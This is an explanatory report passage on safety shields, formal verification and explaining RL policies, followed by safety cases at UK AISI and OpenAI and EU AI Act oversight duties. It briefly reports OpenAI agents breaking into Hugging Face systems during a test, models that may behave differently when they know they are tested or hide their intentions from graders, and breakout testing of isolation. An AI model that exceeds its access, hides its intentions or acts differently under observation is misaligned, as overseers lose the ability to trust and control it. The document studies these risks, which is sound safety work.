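Here s′ is a possible next state, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest chance of breaking the rule that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. Suppose the robot is next to the lane. Driving ahead takes it to the next square with probability 0.95, and from there the lowest achievable risk is 1%. With probability 0.05, it slips into the lane. The risk of driving ahead is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or 5.95%. A shield would allow the move with a limit of 7.5% but block it with a limit of 5%.

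States fall into four groups. In a safe state, every action is within the risk limit. In a critical state, only some actions are. In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the limit, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, the agent has already broken the rule.

A limit above zero can permit more harm than it seems to. If the robot makes 20 moves that each carry an independent 5% chance of slipping into the lane, it has a 64% chance of entering the lane at least once, even though a shield with a limit of 7.5% allows every move. Setting the limit to zero rules this out if the agent starts in a state where at least one action carries no risk.

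*Formal verification* of a policy uses a similar model but checks the agent instead of overriding it. Once the policy is fixed, the world model becomes a chain of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and a program can calculate the chance that the agent ever breaks the rule. The result covers every state in the model, including those that no test run reached. But the program needs to know the agent's action in each state. This is easy in a small grid but impossible when the states include every image a camera might record. UK AISI suspects that full formal verification of advanced AI systems may be too hard in practice.

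After retraining, the developer has to verify the new policy from scratch, whereas a shield calculated from the world model stays valid whatever the new network has learned. Both guarantees require an accurate model and sensors that identify the current state correctly. If the engineers assumed a dry floor, for example, the shield may let the robot brake too late on a wet one. Shields and verification therefore need expert knowledge too, but of the warehouse rather than the network, and other engineers can check it line by line. The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as what is in the parcels.

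### Explaining what a shield blocks

A shield is usually a long table of states and permitted actions, which can be almost as hard to read as a network. Rieder and colleagues explain it with small trees at three levels of detail. In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. One tree shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. Another shows that the car may only brake, because the distance is below 5 metres. The last shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would not prevent a collision.

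Tests of the method used a slippery grid with holes, a highway simulator and a taxiing aircraft that has to stay near the centre line. The table compares the number of entries in some of the shields with the number of nodes in the trees. The figures for the second level are averages.

| Task | Shield | One tree for everything | First level: risk of the state | Second level: permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
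| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first-level trees match the shield exactly in every state, so they don't leave out rare cases as a tree that imitates a network can. Splitting the explanation into levels made the trees much smaller in the largest task, but hardly reduced their size on the three-lane highway with fixed speed. The trees rely on terms that the researchers supplied, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a user study for later, so we don't know how well people understand them.

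These explanations also cover only the shield. An operator can learn from them why the shield stops the robot from driving forward, but not why the agent's network keeps selecting that action.

### When there is no world model

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from recorded runs, because engineers can't always write down how the world works. It trains one network to predict the agent's future reward and another to predict future penalties for breaking safety rules. Both predictions go into a graph that summarises the agent's policy. The graph's nodes are groups of similar states, described in English with predicates that a user supplies, and its arrows are the agent's actions.

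Developers can use the graph to find states where the estimated risk is high, force the agent to take bad actions there and see what goes wrong. They can then add a shield that replaces any action whose estimated risk is above a set limit with one from a separate safety policy. The shield uses learned estimates, so it needs no world model, but it can't guarantee safety. If the network wrongly puts the risk of entering the forklift lane below the limit, the shield will let the robot enter.

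The estimates in the graphs were often inaccurate. Shefin and colleagues tested five agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk estimation as less than 33.5%, but the errors in its results table range from 33.2% to 62.8%, with only one agent below 33.5%. The graph predicted the agent's action correctly 63.4% of the time for an ordinary agent, 42.8% for the same agent under attack, and 31.7% to 34.3% for the three agents with safety measures.

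In a user study of xSRL, 270 people had to say what an agent would do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would succeed. Different groups saw the risk and reward numbers alone, a graph without the numbers, or the full xSRL graph.

| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% |
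| Graph with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues take this as support for combining the two. But adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, where a wrong judgement would matter most. Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, and 70% to 90% of those with the full graph chose correctly. However, everyone had already watched a video of an unprotected agent failing under attack and one of a protected agent succeeding, which weakens this evidence.

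In the attack tests, forcing bad actions half the time made the unprotected agent about 72% less safe, and the best safety policy almost cancelled the effect. However, that policy and the adversary that chose the bad actions came from the same earlier project, which had trained the policy to act as differently as possible from an adversary. The KataGo results are a reason to test the policy with a new attacker that has trained against it.

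### What governments and companies ask for

UK AISI uses safety cases to plan research. Its alignment team breaks down the safety case for a proposed training method into claims, arguments and evidence, and leaves gaps where nobody yet has an answer. The team uses these *safety case sketches* to show outside researchers which problems to work on. Its first sketch covers debate, a method meant to train AI systems to give honest answers by having them argue against each other. The team wants to combine proofs about training with tests of the model's behaviour and internals, because it thinks experiments on current models alone may be too weak. It also says the field is far from being able to complete such a case.

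OpenAI began to discuss safety cases for training after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 29 September it published guidelines for training its most advanced models with reinforcement learning. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not deployment.

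Several of the recommendations address gaps in the evidence from testing. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model that does may behave differently in use. They should store transcripts where an agent can't alter them, and monitor runs live so that a system can pause one before the agent does harm. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training on those grades could teach the model to hide its intentions.

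OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating models from the internet, because it can't yet fully trust their alignment to prevent harm. The reasoning is similar to that behind shields, except that nobody has an exact world model of what a language model with tools might do. OpenAI instead has its strongest models try to break out, which tests the isolation against capable attackers but can't prove that it will hold.

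Companies also have legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from models that the EU's AI Act classes as "general-purpose models with systemic risk". Articles 13 and 14 of the Act apply to a different category, *high-risk* systems, such as some medical devices and systems that help run critical infrastructure.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily and stop it. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other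 EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Neither article prescribes a test of whether overseers understand a system, though a provider could check how well they predict the system's actions in new situations.
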